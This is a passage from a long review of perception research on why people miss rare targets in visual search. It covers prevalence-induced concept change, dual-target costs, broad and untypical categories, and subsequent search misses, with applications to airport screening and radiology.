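In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue. The students had to say whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had called "not blue" at the start.

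Levari and colleagues call this widening of a category as its members become rare "prevalence-induced concept change". In terms of signal detection, the criterion becomes more lenient, the reverse of what usually happens in visual search. They found the same thing when people judged whether faces were threatening, and when people acted as ethics reviewers and decided which of 240 research proposals to allow. Once unethical proposals became rare, the reviewers rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

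The effect is hard to suppress. It appeared even when the researchers told people that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. It also appeared when they asked people to be consistent and promised $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. The promise of money made the change smaller but did not remove it.

The students judging dots were never told whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether this explained the odd result. They recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 51. Each person judged similar dots in two series, one with feedback after every answer and one without. In each series the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they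 didn't.

Their explanation is that people watch different things in the two cases. Suppose that someone misses 10% of blue dots and wrongly calls 10% of the others blue:

| In 100 trials | 50% blue dots | 10% blue dots |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" answers | 50 | 18 |
| Misses | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 5 | 9 |

With feedback, this person notices that nearly all their errors are now false alarms, and becomes stricter. Without feedback, they can notice only that they say "blue" much less often than before. They may think they have become too strict, and become less so.

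I would not treat the second half of this explanation as settled.

If people relax their threshold because they misread the drop in "blue" answers, warning them about the drop should help. But Levari and colleagues gave such a warning, and people still widened what they counted as blue.

According to range–frequency theory, a rival explanation, people judge each item partly by its rank among the items they have seen recently. After a long run of purple dots, a bluish-purple one ranks among the bluest, so it looks blue. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) point out in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that this would explain why warnings don't help, since the comparison happens automatically. They also cite a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the range of the rare category grew at the same time, which kept the ambiguous items at the same relative position.

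But range–frequency theory does not easily explain another result. When Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who did the series with feedback first did not widen the category in the later series without feedback. They seem to have carried over what they had learned about how rare the targets were. Both explanations may be partly right.

### Which effect to expect

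Feedback does not fully explain the misses, because radiologists get no immediate feedback in the clinic and still missed more of the cancers that Wolfe's group added to their workload. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, suggest that what people know about the frequency of targets matters. Radiologists know that cancer is rare, and feedback is another way to learn that. In their review of earlier work, widening was most reliable when people had no feedback, did not know how common the targets were, and had no clear standard for what counted as one. For example, it is less clear what counts as a blue dot or an unethical proposal than what counts as a letter T.

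Their own experiment used a task in between, picking out blast cells, which are abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. They analysed results from 25 novices and 21 people who worked with blood samples, most of them medical technologists. With feedback, both groups became stricter when the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals did so less. Without feedback, neither group changed reliably. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found much the same with images of skin lesions.

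Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a T among Ls. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets when 20% of displays had one than when 80% did. Without feedback, another 98 people showed no reliable change in misses but made more false alarms when targets were rare. This counts slightly against the idea that a category widens only if it is vague, since a T is a very clearly defined target. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets, which could happen with any target that is hard to find.

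People can also be slow to give up a criterion they learned under different conditions. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, had 48 students play firefighters who removed explosive cylinders from a virtual building. Some trained with about six explosive cylinders per search and then moved to searches with about two. Although the researchers truthfully told them that there would be far fewer, these students still removed more harmless cylinders than students who had trained with two. Every group missed few explosive cylinders, so the experiment can't show whether people would miss more after the opposite change, from few hazards to many.

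Each of these feedback experiments varied how often one kind of target appeared. In Godwin's mixed search, a tone marked every error, so the conditions favoured a stricter criterion for the rare category. Real screeners can't have feedback on every bag because, as *When experience does not promote expertise* notes about fake IDs, nobody would need a screener if the right answer were already known. Without that feedback, people might not treat all rare categories alike. They could keep missing an item they know is rare, while stretching a vaguer category, such as "suspicious object", to cover more and more harmless things. Even a lenient criterion would not guarantee that they find the real targets, because it only helps with objects they look at.

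## How attention favours the common categories

A screener who checks a bag for knives and explosives starts with mental templates of both. The templates draw her eyes to objects that share a colour or shape with one of them. She compares each object she looks at with the templates, and either reports it or moves on. If nothing matches, she stops searching and clears the bag. She may look at an explosive and reject it because her criterion for explosives is strict. She can also miss it because its template is weak, because her eyes go first to things that look like knives, or because she stops searching before she reaches it.

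Eye tracking can separate some of these failures. Researchers call a miss a search error if the person never looked at the target, and an identification error if they looked at it but didn't report it.

### Holding two templates

In Godwin's X-ray experiment, people's sensitivity was lower when they looked for metal weapons and explosives together than when they looked for either alone. Tamaryn Menneer and her collaborators have traced part of this dual-target cost to reduced guidance of attention towards targets (Menneer, Cave and colleagues, 2019, *The relationship between working memory and the dual-target cost in visual search*).

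*Using the Dual-Target Cost to Explore the Nature of Search Target Representations* (Stroud, Menneer and colleagues) found that people searching for one colour were very efficient, because they looked at objects of similar colours. When they searched for two colours at once, they became less efficient, and the less alike the two colours were, the more often they looked at objects that resembled neither. *Search for multiple targets of different colours* (Stroud, Menneer and colleagues, 2011) also found that people became less selective about colour, with abstract shapes modelled partly on guns. No display held more than one target, so people weren't losing time on a second one.

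Someone with two perfect templates would look only at things that resemble a knife or an explosive. Looking at objects that resemble neither suggests that the templates have become less precise. But some of the dual-target cost would arise even with perfect templates, because the searcher also has to check objects that resemble the second target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) gives the example of X-ray images of bags, where a screener looking only for metal weapons can ignore the orange regions, which might be explosives, but one looking for both can ignore only the light and green regions.

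*Concurrent evaluation of independently cued features during perceptual decisions and saccadic targeting* (2019) measured this second kind of disadvantage. When people looked for a target with one tilt, their first eye movement went to the target on 71% of trials, to a similar distractor on 18%, and to each of the dissimilar distractors on 5%. When they looked for either of two tilts, it went to the target on 47% of trials and to each dissimilar distractor on 19%. Those dissimilar distractors resembled the other tilt people were looking for, so checking them was reasonable, but it left less time for the target that was there.

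The loss in performance from searching for two targets at once also depends on the pair. According to *Guide Search by a Set of Colors* (2019), researchers have found a clear loss in searches for real-world objects, but little or none when the targets differ only in shape, have very similar colours or are related in meaning. A screener looking for knives might therefore be able to add guns with little loss, since both are metal, while explosives would need a separate template.

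Researchers disagree about whether people use two templates at once. *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search* argues that they may, with each template less precise than a single one would be, because people remember objects less precisely when they have to remember more of them. The paper cites an experiment by Solomon and colleagues in which people searched for one target while remembering something irrelevant to the search. Their eye movements became less accurate, as they do in two-target search, which counts against the objection that people might simply move their eyes differently when they have two targets to find.

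*Procedural Control Versus Resources as Potential Origins of Human Hyper Selectivity* describes evidence for the opposite view. A brief flash of colour attracts attention if it matches a colour people are looking for, so researchers can use flashes to find out which template is active. In an experiment with two target colours, people seemed to use only one as a template at a time.

Neither view alone explains why the *rare* category suffers most. Godwin's observers showed the dual-target cost overall, including those who saw metal weapons and explosives equally often, so something else must make people favour one template over the other. If they can use only one at a time, they have a good reason to start with the common category. When knives appear on 45% of trials and explosives on 5%, people who search for knives first are looking for nine out of ten targets. If they can use both templates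 at once, they could still maintain the knife template better.

### Where people look first

Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students as they looked for a T or an O among 24 letters. The distractors were Ls, which look like Ts, and Qs, which look like Os. In one block of 150 trials, each target appeared on 10% of trials. In another block, the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials, 40 with one target and 10 with the other, so that the first appeared on 27.5% of trials and the second on 12.5%.

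In the block with the extra trials, the students looked first at lookalikes of the more common target. If Ts were more common, they started with the Ls. This preference lasted for about twelve fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) and then faded, perhaps only because fewer of the favoured lookalikes were left to check. In both blocks, the students looked at about 17 of the 24 letters on target-free trials before answering "absent". So they typically skipped about seven letters, and the frequency of the targets influenced which letters they skipped.

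The students missed 23% of the more common target and 33% of the rarer one. Most of this gap came from trials on which they never looked at the target, which made up 11% of trials with the more common target and 19% with the rarer one. Identification errors did not reliably differ. However, these averages include the block in which both targets were equally frequent, and the researchers could not show that the extra trials had widened the gap, so their evidence about the resulting misses is weaker than their evidence about where people looked.

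People also learn to favour a feature that tends to accompany the target but doesn't define it. *Statistically learned color-target associations bias attentional guidance and fixations for search decisions*, a conference abstract with preliminary results, describes a search in which objects of one colour were more likely to be the target. When a display contained that colour, people looked first at an item of that colour 76.5% of the time, and this tendency strengthened during the session. They also spent less time looking at distractors in other colours, so they may have judged those objects more hastily.

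Where people look depends on how the task is worded as well as on frequency. Suppose a display has six red letters and two green ones, exactly one letter is the target, and the question is whether the target is red. Checking the two green letters would settle it. But Rajsic, Wilson and Pratt found in *Confirmation Bias in Visual Search* that people tend to inspect items that match the template set by the question, here the red letters, even when another strategy would take fewer steps. The tendency weakened when people had plenty of time to prepare.

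Walenchok, Goldinger and Hout (2020), in *The confirmation and prevalence biases in visual search reflect separate underlying processes*, tested whether frequency could override this habit by varying how often targets had the colour named in the cue. People kept inspecting the cued colour even when targets rarely had it, yet they detected the common targets more fluently. In further experiments for his doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Relationship Between Visual Confirmation Bias and the Low-Prevalence Effect*, Walenchok (2018) found that people often missed rare targets whether or not these matched the cue. He concluded that the cue directs attention, while rarity makes people fail to perceive the target.

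This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the result for Ts and Os, where frequency clearly directed attention. The instructions may explain the difference. People given a cue know which colour to think about, whereas Becker's students had two equally important targets and could use experience to choose between them. If so, instructions can change what people look at first. But Walenchok's participants missed rare targets even in the colour they tended to inspect, so getting people to look at the right objects may not be enough.

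### Looking without recognising

The most direct way to test whether people miss rare targets because they stop searching early is to give them a search they can't cut short. Michael Hout and three colleagues did this in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), which reports four experiments. In some, people searched ordinary displays while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In others, they watched rapid streams of pictures that they couldn't end early, and they still missed more of the rare targets than of the common ones.

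Losing attention before a stream ends should make people miss common targets too, so it probably doesn't explain why they miss rare ones more often. The eye tracking suggests a failure of recognition, because people failed to recognise rare targets even when they looked straight at them, according to Collins and Schmidt's summary of the study in a 2026 conference abstract. Becker and colleagues add that people's attention was better guided towards more frequent targets, so Hout's experiments support both recognition and guidance as explanations.

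Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) count such misses among "looked but failed to see" errors, along with typos that readers overlook and cyclists whom drivers fail to see at an intersection. They argue that these errors come from processes that usually serve people well.

People may miss rare targets because they apply a stricter criterion to the rare category, or because they have had less recent practice at finding it. People generally find a target faster and more accurately if they have just seen it. In most experiments a rare target is both less expected and less recently seen, so the two influences are hard to tell apart. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) separated them in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation to the emergence* by making the rarity predictable.

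Sixteen people looked for a T among Ls in displays of 16 coloured shapes. Two kinds of display alternated strictly: target-rich displays, 95% of which contained a target, and target-poor displays, 5% of which did. The researchers presented them in pairs to help people notice the pattern, and a tone marked every error. One group looked for a T of the same colour throughout. These people expected few targets in the target-poor displays, but they had usually just seen the same target in a target-rich one. The other group looked for a different colour in each kind of display, so their rare target was unexpected and seldom repeated.

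In the target-poor displays, both groups were less likely to recognise a target they had looked at. The effect was about twice as large in the group whose colour alternated. Only that group took longer to respond to a rare target after first looking at it. Godwin and colleagues suggest that repetition and expectation may contribute about equally to these recognition failures.

That even split is only a rough guess. The coefficients of their statistical model imply that the alternating-colour group failed to recognise about 1% of the common targets they looked at and 6% of the rare ones, compared with about 1.5% and 4% for the same-colour group. Each person saw only 16 rare targets, so with eight people in each group these percentages would amount to about eight unrecognised rare targets against five. The result is statistically significant, but a couple of careless people could have changed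 it considerably.

Neither rarity nor the colour condition affected how long people took to first look at the target. Each display began with a reminder of the colour to look for, so people needed only one template at a time and the rare target had no competition. The result is therefore compatible with the evidence that people look first at lookalikes of the common target. In other experiments, where people looked for two kinds of target at once, *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that they first looked at the common kind sooner if the two kinds looked different.

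If repetition matters, telling people that explosives may appear won't fully replace seeing one. Godwin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a symbol before each trial indicated how likely a target was, but had only weak effects. They suggest that people estimate this likelihood from what they have seen, and that a cue can't easily override their estimate.

### One stopping time for every category

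People usually have only one "absent" key, and pressing it ends the search for everything on the list. They can't stop looking for knives after two seconds and keep looking for explosives for another four unless they deliberately search twice. Their quitting threshold applies to all categories but doesn't affect them all equally.

Suppose a display has six objects that resemble knives and six that resemble explosives, and one of the twelve may be a real target. The observer recognises any target she looks at. The table compares checking the objects in random order with checking the knife-like ones first.

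| Objects checked before quitting | Random order: either kind missed | Knife-like first: knives missed | Knife-like first: explosives missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Real observers don't sort objects this neatly, but if they tend even slightly to leave explosive-like objects until later, explosives will make up a larger share of the targets they miss. Stopping early will also cause more misses for targets that take longer to recognise.

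Early quitting can cause many misses. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-tracking study by Peltier and Becker in which people had never looked at 76% of the targets they missed. But targets appeared on only 10% of trials in that study, which encourages people to give up early. The percentage of missed targets that people never looked at may be lower when half the trials contain a target, as in most experiments with several categories.

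The 2024 paper challenges the quitting-threshold explanation. If early quitting causes most of the low-prevalence effect, the effect should shrink when nobody can quit. In the first experiment, some people searched still displays of 24 letters, while others watched letters drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target, with no key for "absent". Rarity increased misses by a similar amount in both groups. In the second experiment, people looked for two targets, one with a frequency of 40% and the other 10%. They missed a larger share of the rare targets in both the still and the moving displays, again by similar margins.

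Becker and colleagues suggest an activation threshold instead. In models of search, an object's activation is roughly how strongly it attracts attention as a possible target. If people examine only objects that reach a certain level of activation, and rare targets reach it less often, people can miss them even without deciding to quit the search.

They also argue that quitting can't explain the result for still displays with two targets, because a single quitting threshold covers both. As the table shows, that follows only if people examine objects in no particular order. Even in the moving displays, each letter left the screen after about six seconds, so someone who was slower to get to the rare target could miss it without choosing to stop. The moving displays do show that people miss rare targets without choosing to end the search, but not that shortage of time is harmless.

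More time may not help the rare category much either. In an experiment with 160 people, Becker and colleagues again added extra trials to a search for Ts and Os. People then took about 150 milliseconds longer, on average, to answer "absent". But when all the extra trials contained the same target, people got no better at finding the other one. The researchers think people would spend any additional time on more lookalikes of the favoured target.

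### How the losses combine

None of these processes can be the whole story. Better guidance can't explain LaBerge and Tweedy's result, because people saw only one object at a time. Failure to recognise targets can't explain the ones that people never looked at. Early quitting can't explain the misses in picture streams. But the processes can easily operate in the same search, because finding a target requires both looking at it in time and recognising it:

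share found = share looked at in time × share of those recognised

Suppose people look at 90% of knives in time and recognise 95% of those, but look at only 70% of explosives in time and recognise 70% of those. They will find about 86% of the knives and 49% of the explosives. If they looked at explosives as reliably as knives, they would find 63% of them. If they instead recognised the explosives they looked at as reliably as knives, they would find about 67%. Either improvement alone would close less than half of the gap.

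People can miss a rare target because they never look at it or because they look at it without recognising it, and the balance between the two probably depends on the task. When common and rare targets look very different, as Ts and Os do, people can search for one at the expense of the other, and never looking may be the larger problem. When the targets look alike, the same eye movements can find both, so more of the difference in misses should come from failures of recognition.

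## Categories that are broad, untypical or hard to see

The Ts and Os in Becker's experiments looked much the same every time, so people could hold a precise template of each in mind. Nobody can do that for "anything explosive", because explosives come in many shapes. Radiologists have an even vaguer list of targets, because someone who checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia should also report a broken rib, a tumour or anything else that might matter to the patient. One review found these other discoveries, called incidental findings, in 24% of a mixed collection of cases, but any particular kind must be much rarer.

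### Exact pictures and whole categories

Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill built a laboratory model of this problem for *How did I miss that?*. In an earlier study from Wolfe's laboratory, 20 of 24 radiologists failed to report a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan. Radiologists don't look for gorillas, so that result is weak evidence of how they miss tumours. The new task needed targets that people knew about and still missed.

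In a task the researchers called mixed hybrid search, observers memorise several targets, some exact pictures ("this rabbit", "this spoon") and some whole categories ("masks", "furniture"), and then search displays for any of them. The exact pictures stand for the radiologist's main question and the categories for incidental findings.

In the first experiment, twelve people memorized their targets and had to pass a memory test without error. They then searched displays of 4, 8 or 16 photographs, half of which contained a target, and learned after each trial whether they were right. Some blocks had only exact pictures as targets, and others had only categories. The mixed block had three of each, which appeared equally often. In that block, people missed 9% of the exact pictures and 27% of the objects from the target categories.

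People missed more categorical targets in the mixed block than any kind of target in the other blocks, although the comparison with the block of six categories fell just short of the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Wolfe and his colleagues had expected mixing to do some harm. If people set their quitting threshold partly by how quickly they find the easy targets, they will tend to stop searching too soon to find the difficult ones. People answered "absent" slightly sooner in the mixed block than when they had six categories to find, which fits this explanation.

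Over 600 mixed trials, each exact picture and each category appeared about 50 times, but the computer drew each category's targets from 50 different photographs, so a typical mask or chair appeared only once. Godwin's experiment with alternating displays suggested that recent practice with a target helps people recognise it, and here only the exact pictures gave people much practice. Part of the disadvantage of broad categories may therefore come from rarity, because a broad category divides its appearances among many different objects.

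### Breadth and rarity together

The second experiment varied how many of the targets were categorical. Another twelve people searched for three pictures and three categories, again with a target on half the trials:

| Categories' share of targets | Trials with a categorical target | Categorical targets missed | Trials with an exact picture | Exact pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 37.5% | 40% | 5% |
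| 50% | 25% | 23% | 25% | 9% |
| 80% | 40% | 14% | 10% | 17% |

When categories were rare, people missed their members more than seven times as often as the common pictures. The miss rates were not reliably different (14% and 17%) when categories were four times as common as pictures. At least in a task this simple, enough experience of finding a broad category's members can therefore make up for its template being vaguer than that of an exact picture.

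Rarity raised the miss rate more for categories than for pictures. When a target's frequency fell from 40% of trials to 10%, the miss rate rose by 12 percentage points for pictures and by 23.5 for categories. If the effects of breadth and rarity simply added up, people would have missed 26% of the rare categorical targets (5% for common pictures, plus 12 points for rarity and 9 for breadth), but they missed 37.5%.

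The larger rise in misses for broad categories may not reflect a special effect of rarity on them. In the signal detection model, an observer misses a share Φ(λ − d′) of targets, so the z value of the miss rate gives the threshold's position relative to the centre of the target curve. When targets became rarer, this position moved from −1.64 to −0.95 for pictures, a shift of 0.69, and from −1.08 to −0.32 for categories, a shift of 0.76. The shifts are nearly the same size, but the one for categories added more misses because the threshold was already nearer the middle of the bell curve, where a shift of a given size causes more misses.

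The calculation uses group averages and attributes every miss to the threshold, although people surely never looked at some of the targets. But it suggests that, in this task, becoming somewhat stricter about a rare target causes few extra misses if people find it easily to begin with, and many if they already miss it often.

Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, found evidence that the misses did not come from observers forgetting their categories or being unsure what belonged in them. When they repeated the version with rare categories, twelve new observers missed 30% of the categorical targets. Another twelve, who had only one picture and one category to remember, still missed 26%. On occasional trials, a red box marked a single object and observers only had to decide whether it was a target. On these trials, they recognised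 98% of the categorical targets and, in the version with three categories, never mistook a distractor for one.

So people knew what belonged to their categories. In the ordinary search, they must have either failed to look at the targets or looked at them without identifying them. Nartker and colleagues think the second is more likely, but they did not track eye movements. The misses were also spread fairly evenly across categories, so one odd category is unlikely to have produced the result.

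Nartker's observers missed nearly a third of the categorical targets, even though they got no feedback after the practice trials. The evidence on feedback suggests that the lack of it might have led them to relax their criterion for rare targets. These experiments did not vary how common the categories were, so it isn't clear how many of the misses were due to rarity and how many to breadth.

Rubtsova and Gorbunova (2022), in *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, found the same advantage for specific targets in an online experiment in which 14 people searched for particular foods or for whole categories such as "bakery". They relate this to Maxfield and Zelinsky's finding that a narrow label such as "dalmatian" guides search better than "dog", and "dog" better than "animal". This matters to anyone who writes a list of things to look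 for, because "suspicious object" is a very broad label.

All of these observers searched for everyday objects, such as hats and furniture. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill present the task as a model of incidental findings but leave open how well it matches clinical practice. A radiologist's main target isn't a fixed picture either, because pneumonia looks different in different patients.

### What comes to mind first

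Some members of a category come to mind much more readily than others. Most people asked to name a bird will think of a robin before a penguin. In *The influence of category representativeness on the low prevalence effect*, Ryan O'Donnell and Brad Wyble tested whether this affects how much more often people miss targets when they are rare. By representativeness they mean how good an example of its category an item is.

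Researchers gave 44 students 45 seconds to list as many items as they could in the category of things that passengers may not take on board a plane. Guns came first, with 25 mentions, and knives second, with 23. Only 13 students listed bombs, and none listed gas cans.

Fifty other people then searched for prohibited items. Each display had four photographs, one on each side of a central cross, and people had two seconds to press the arrow key that pointed to the prohibited item, or the spacebar if there was none. The instructions showed examples of several prohibited items, but only knives and gas cans appeared in the trials. Half of the 400 trials had a target. For some people, 180 targets were knives and 20 were gas cans, and for the others the numbers were reversed. The common item therefore appeared on 45% of trials and the rare one on 5%. A second experiment, with 51 people, used water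 bottles and fireworks instead.

| Item | Students who named it (of 44) | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 23 | 5.3% | 16.2% |
| Gas cans | 0 | 12.2% | 55.2% |
| Water bottles | 12 | 9.4% | 29.2% |
| Fireworks | 2 | 8.1% | 40.4% |

Rarity raised the miss rate by 11 percentage points for knives and by 43 for gas cans. It also added about 150 milliseconds to the time people took to find knives and about 310 milliseconds for gas cans.

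The first experiment leaves room for doubt on its own. People missed more gas cans than knives even when both were common, so gas cans may be harder to recognise, and students may not know them well. Knives are also more frightening. The second experiment addresses much of this doubt by comparing water bottles and fireworks, which students had rated as about equally pleasant. People found the two equally well when they were common, and a gap appeared only when they were rare, so a fixed difference in visibility is unlikely to explain it.

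Here the effects combine more strongly than those of breadth and rarity did. In the same z units as before, rarity raised the miss rate by 0.63 for knives but by 1.30 for gas cans, and by 0.77 for water bottles but by 1.16 for fireworks. If rarity had raised the miss rate for gas cans only as much as it did for knives, people would have missed about 30% of the rare gas cans instead of 55%. Rarity therefore seems to increase misses more for an item that seldom comes to mind than for one that is generally difficult.

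O'Donnell and Wyble explain this with a model in which each kind of target has its own level of activation. The instructions first activate the items that people think of as typical. As the search goes on, finding a target raises the activation of its kind, while the activation of kinds that people did not find falls slightly. Each find also reminds people of the whole category, which raises the activation of all its members in proportion to how typical they are.

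Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rare item loses 1 point each time people find the common one, and that the reminder restores 0.8 points if the rare item is a knife but only 0.2 if it is a gas can. After people have found the common item nine times, knives will have lost 1.8 points and gas cans 7.2. Prior knowledge slows a typical item's decline but doesn't stop it. In both experiments, people found the common but untypical item more often than the rare but typical one, so recent experience had a larger effect than prior knowledge at these frequencies.

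The model fits the results, but other explanations would too. Because O'Donnell and Wyble did not track eye movements, they could not tell whether gas cans failed to attract attention or whether people looked at them and didn't think of them as prohibited. People had only four photographs to check, so the second seems quite possible. Learning during the session might also explain the results for fireworks. Fireworks vary a lot in appearance, and someone who sees 180 of them has far more chance to learn what they can look like than someone who sees 20.

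These experiments used only two pairs of items, and each person saw just 20 rare targets. People also differed greatly in how well they found rare gas cans (the standard deviation was about 22 percentage points). Still, with around 25 people in each group, the experiments are larger than most in this field, and both found effects in the same direction.

Rubtsova and Gorbunova offer weaker support. In their second experiment, 23 people looked for food among objects such as cars and shoes, and found fruit and vegetables more accurately than spices, which are less typical foods. But spices appeared on only 15% of trials, compared with 65% for fruit and vegetables, and on none of the first 60 trials. The researchers conclude that frequency was the main factor, but their design can't separate frequency from typicality because the untypical foods were always the rare ones.

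### Does standing out protect a rare target?

Biggs, Adamo and Mitroff (2014), in *Rare, but obviously there*, studied how search accuracy depends on a target's frequency and its salience, or how much it stands out. O'Donnell and Wyble credit this work with identifying salience as a driver of search behaviour. That is a reason to expect people to find conspicuous rare items more often than inconspicuous ones, but rarity may still make conspicuous items easier to miss.

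Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect that being easy to see partly protects a target from the effect of rarity. As the formula for the best threshold showed, when targets appear 1% of the time, the best observer misses 90% of those with a d′ of 2 but only 20% of those with a d′ of 4. If the targets appeared half the time, these miss rates would be 16% and 2%. Rarity still multiplies the miss rate for the easy target, but the best observer finds most of these targets. The best observer is also stricter about the difficult target than about the easy one, because weak evidence does less to outweigh the knowledge that a target is unlikely.

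When the frequencies are less extreme, rarity may not affect how often people miss a conspicuous target. For example, when Chan and Chan's students watched only a few coloured bars, they caught nearly all the green ones, whether green was rare or common. *The Target Prevalence Effect is Mitigated by Less Resource Demanding Stimuli*, a conference abstract, reports a similar result for a single kind of target. People watched for a rotated scene that was present on either 10% or 90% of trials. They missed fewer targets when the pictures showed nature than when they showed cities, and rarity made less difference with the nature pictures. The researchers attribute this to natural scenes needing less attention.

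Another disadvantage of inconspicuous targets is that looking again may not help. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, had 22 people search for Ts among Ls and showed them every display twice. If people miss targets by chance, someone who misses 20% of them should miss the same one twice only 4% of the time. When both Ts in a display were clearly visible, people made an error both times on 4.8% of displays, about what chance predicts. When one T was faint, the figure rose to 17.8%. Mostly people missed the same T both times, and they did this nearly twice as often as chance predicts.

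This experiment compared faint targets with clear ones, not rare targets with common ones. But if people are already strict about a rare kind of target, they are unlikely to be much better at finding a faint example of it on the second attempt.

### Which rare categories are most at risk

On this evidence, people should be most likely to miss a rare category if its members vary a lot, seldom come to mind and don't stand out. This is an extrapolation, because no experiment here combined all three. There is also no good basis for ranking the three, because the experiments differed in other ways. People missed 55% of rare gas cans when they had two seconds per display and were looking for a single target that appeared on 5% of trials. Another group missed 37.5% of rare categorical targets, but they could take their time and were looking for three categories that together appeared on 10% of trials.

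The effect of breadth has been replicated most often, but in small groups, and the studies compare categories with pictures that people saw repeatedly. Fewer experiments have tested typicality, but they provide better evidence that rarity impairs detection of some items more than others, because O'Donnell and Wyble swapped which item was rare and never showed the same photograph twice. The case for visibility rests more on theory and on searches for a single kind of target.

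Breadth and typicality also depend on who is searching. O'Donnell and Wyble cite research in which screeners with more training were better at detecting improvised explosives. They suggest that long experience may make such items seem more typical to the searcher. Few of their students thought of bombs, but a professional screener might well think of them first and overlook something the students would have named.

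## When a common and a rare target appear together

A traveller's bag might hold both a water bottle, which screeners find many times a day, and a blade, which they hardly ever find. Nearly all the experiments described so far put at most one target in a display, so they don't show whether finding the bottle makes a screener more likely to miss the blade.

In the 1960s, decades before psychologists studied the problem, radiologists noticed that someone who had found one abnormality in an image often overlooked another. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that the reader felt satisfied with the first find and stopped looking. Psychologists now prefer "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, cite an estimate that these misses make up to a third of certain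 kinds of reading error in radiology.

The term covers only the extra misses that come from having found something else. Suppose screeners find 60% of blades that are alone in a bag, and 50% of blades that lie beside a bottle they have already found. They miss 50% of the blades beside a bottle, but only ten percentage points of that count, because they miss 40% even when the blade is alone.

### Easy targets and hard ones

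Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, were the first to show the effect outside radiology, in ten experiments with untrained people. Observers looked for Ts among shapes that were nearly Ts, and each display held zero, one or two targets. Some Ts were dark and easy to see, while others were as pale as most of the distractors. People missed more of the pale Ts after finding a dark one. They also missed second targets when both Ts were pale, and even when the two differed only in orientation, so the effect doesn't require one target to be easier to see than the other.

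The size of the effect depended on how common each type of target was relative to the other, on time pressure and rewards, and on how many targets people expected. Fleck and colleagues concluded that people are more likely to miss a second target when they think a particular target is unlikely and feel pressed to work efficiently. They suggest that a screener who spots a water bottle might then miss a box cutter.

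In real bags the bottle would probably be both easier to spot and more common, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Adamo and colleagues still consider it an open question whether people make more of these errors when only one category is rare. They cite evidence that the errors increase when targets of every kind are rare, but that is a different condition.

### Do people stop too soon?

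If readers stopped early because finding one abnormality satisfied them, they should finish images with two abnormalities sooner than images with one, because they would find the first one sooner. In 1991, Berbaum and other researchers timed radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists spent about as long on both kinds of image, but still missed more of the second abnormalities. A later study found shorter times for images with two abnormalities, but its 30-second limit cut readers off on more than 80% of trials.

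Eye-tracking results also count against the simplest version of the theory. In a laboratory search that Adamo and colleagues review, people rarely stopped right after finding the first target, and they had looked at about half of the second targets they missed. In one X-ray study, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

Another explanation is that a found target uses up attention or memory that the rest of the search needs. When researchers removed the first target from the screen as soon as people found it, people missed fewer second targets. People were also prone to miss a second target if their eyes reached it within about half a second of landing on the first. Clutter around a target made people miss it more often if they had already found another target, but not if it was the only one.

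Early stopping has nevertheless regained some support. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and asked 60 people without medical training to find them. Each scene with two faces, one easy and one hard, had matching versions with one face removed, so the hard face looked exactly the same with or without the easy one. People found 58% of hard faces that appeared alone and 48% of those that appeared with an easy one.

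The researchers then compared search times in scenes where people had missed the hard face. People searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up when there was nothing else to find, and for 12.8 seconds when they had found an easy face, not counting the time they took to report that face. Earlier studies mostly measured total time, which includes the time spent dealing with the first target and so could have hidden such a difference.

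The presence of an easy face tended to cause fewer misses of hard faces among people who usually kept searching for longer after finding one face. The correlation was modest (−0.32, accounting for about a tenth of the variation between people), and nobody was told to search for longer, so we can't be sure that extra time would have helped people find the faces they missed. Eighteen radiologists also missed more hard faces when an easy one was present, finding 50% of them compared with 69% of those that appeared alone. That group was too small for a precise estimate, but there was no sign that experience in reading medical images prevents these misses in an unfamiliar search.

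Hollingworth and colleagues don't claim that early stopping explains every miss. It can't explain why people look straight at a second target and fail to report it, unless they would have recognised it if they had looked again.

### Looking for more of the same

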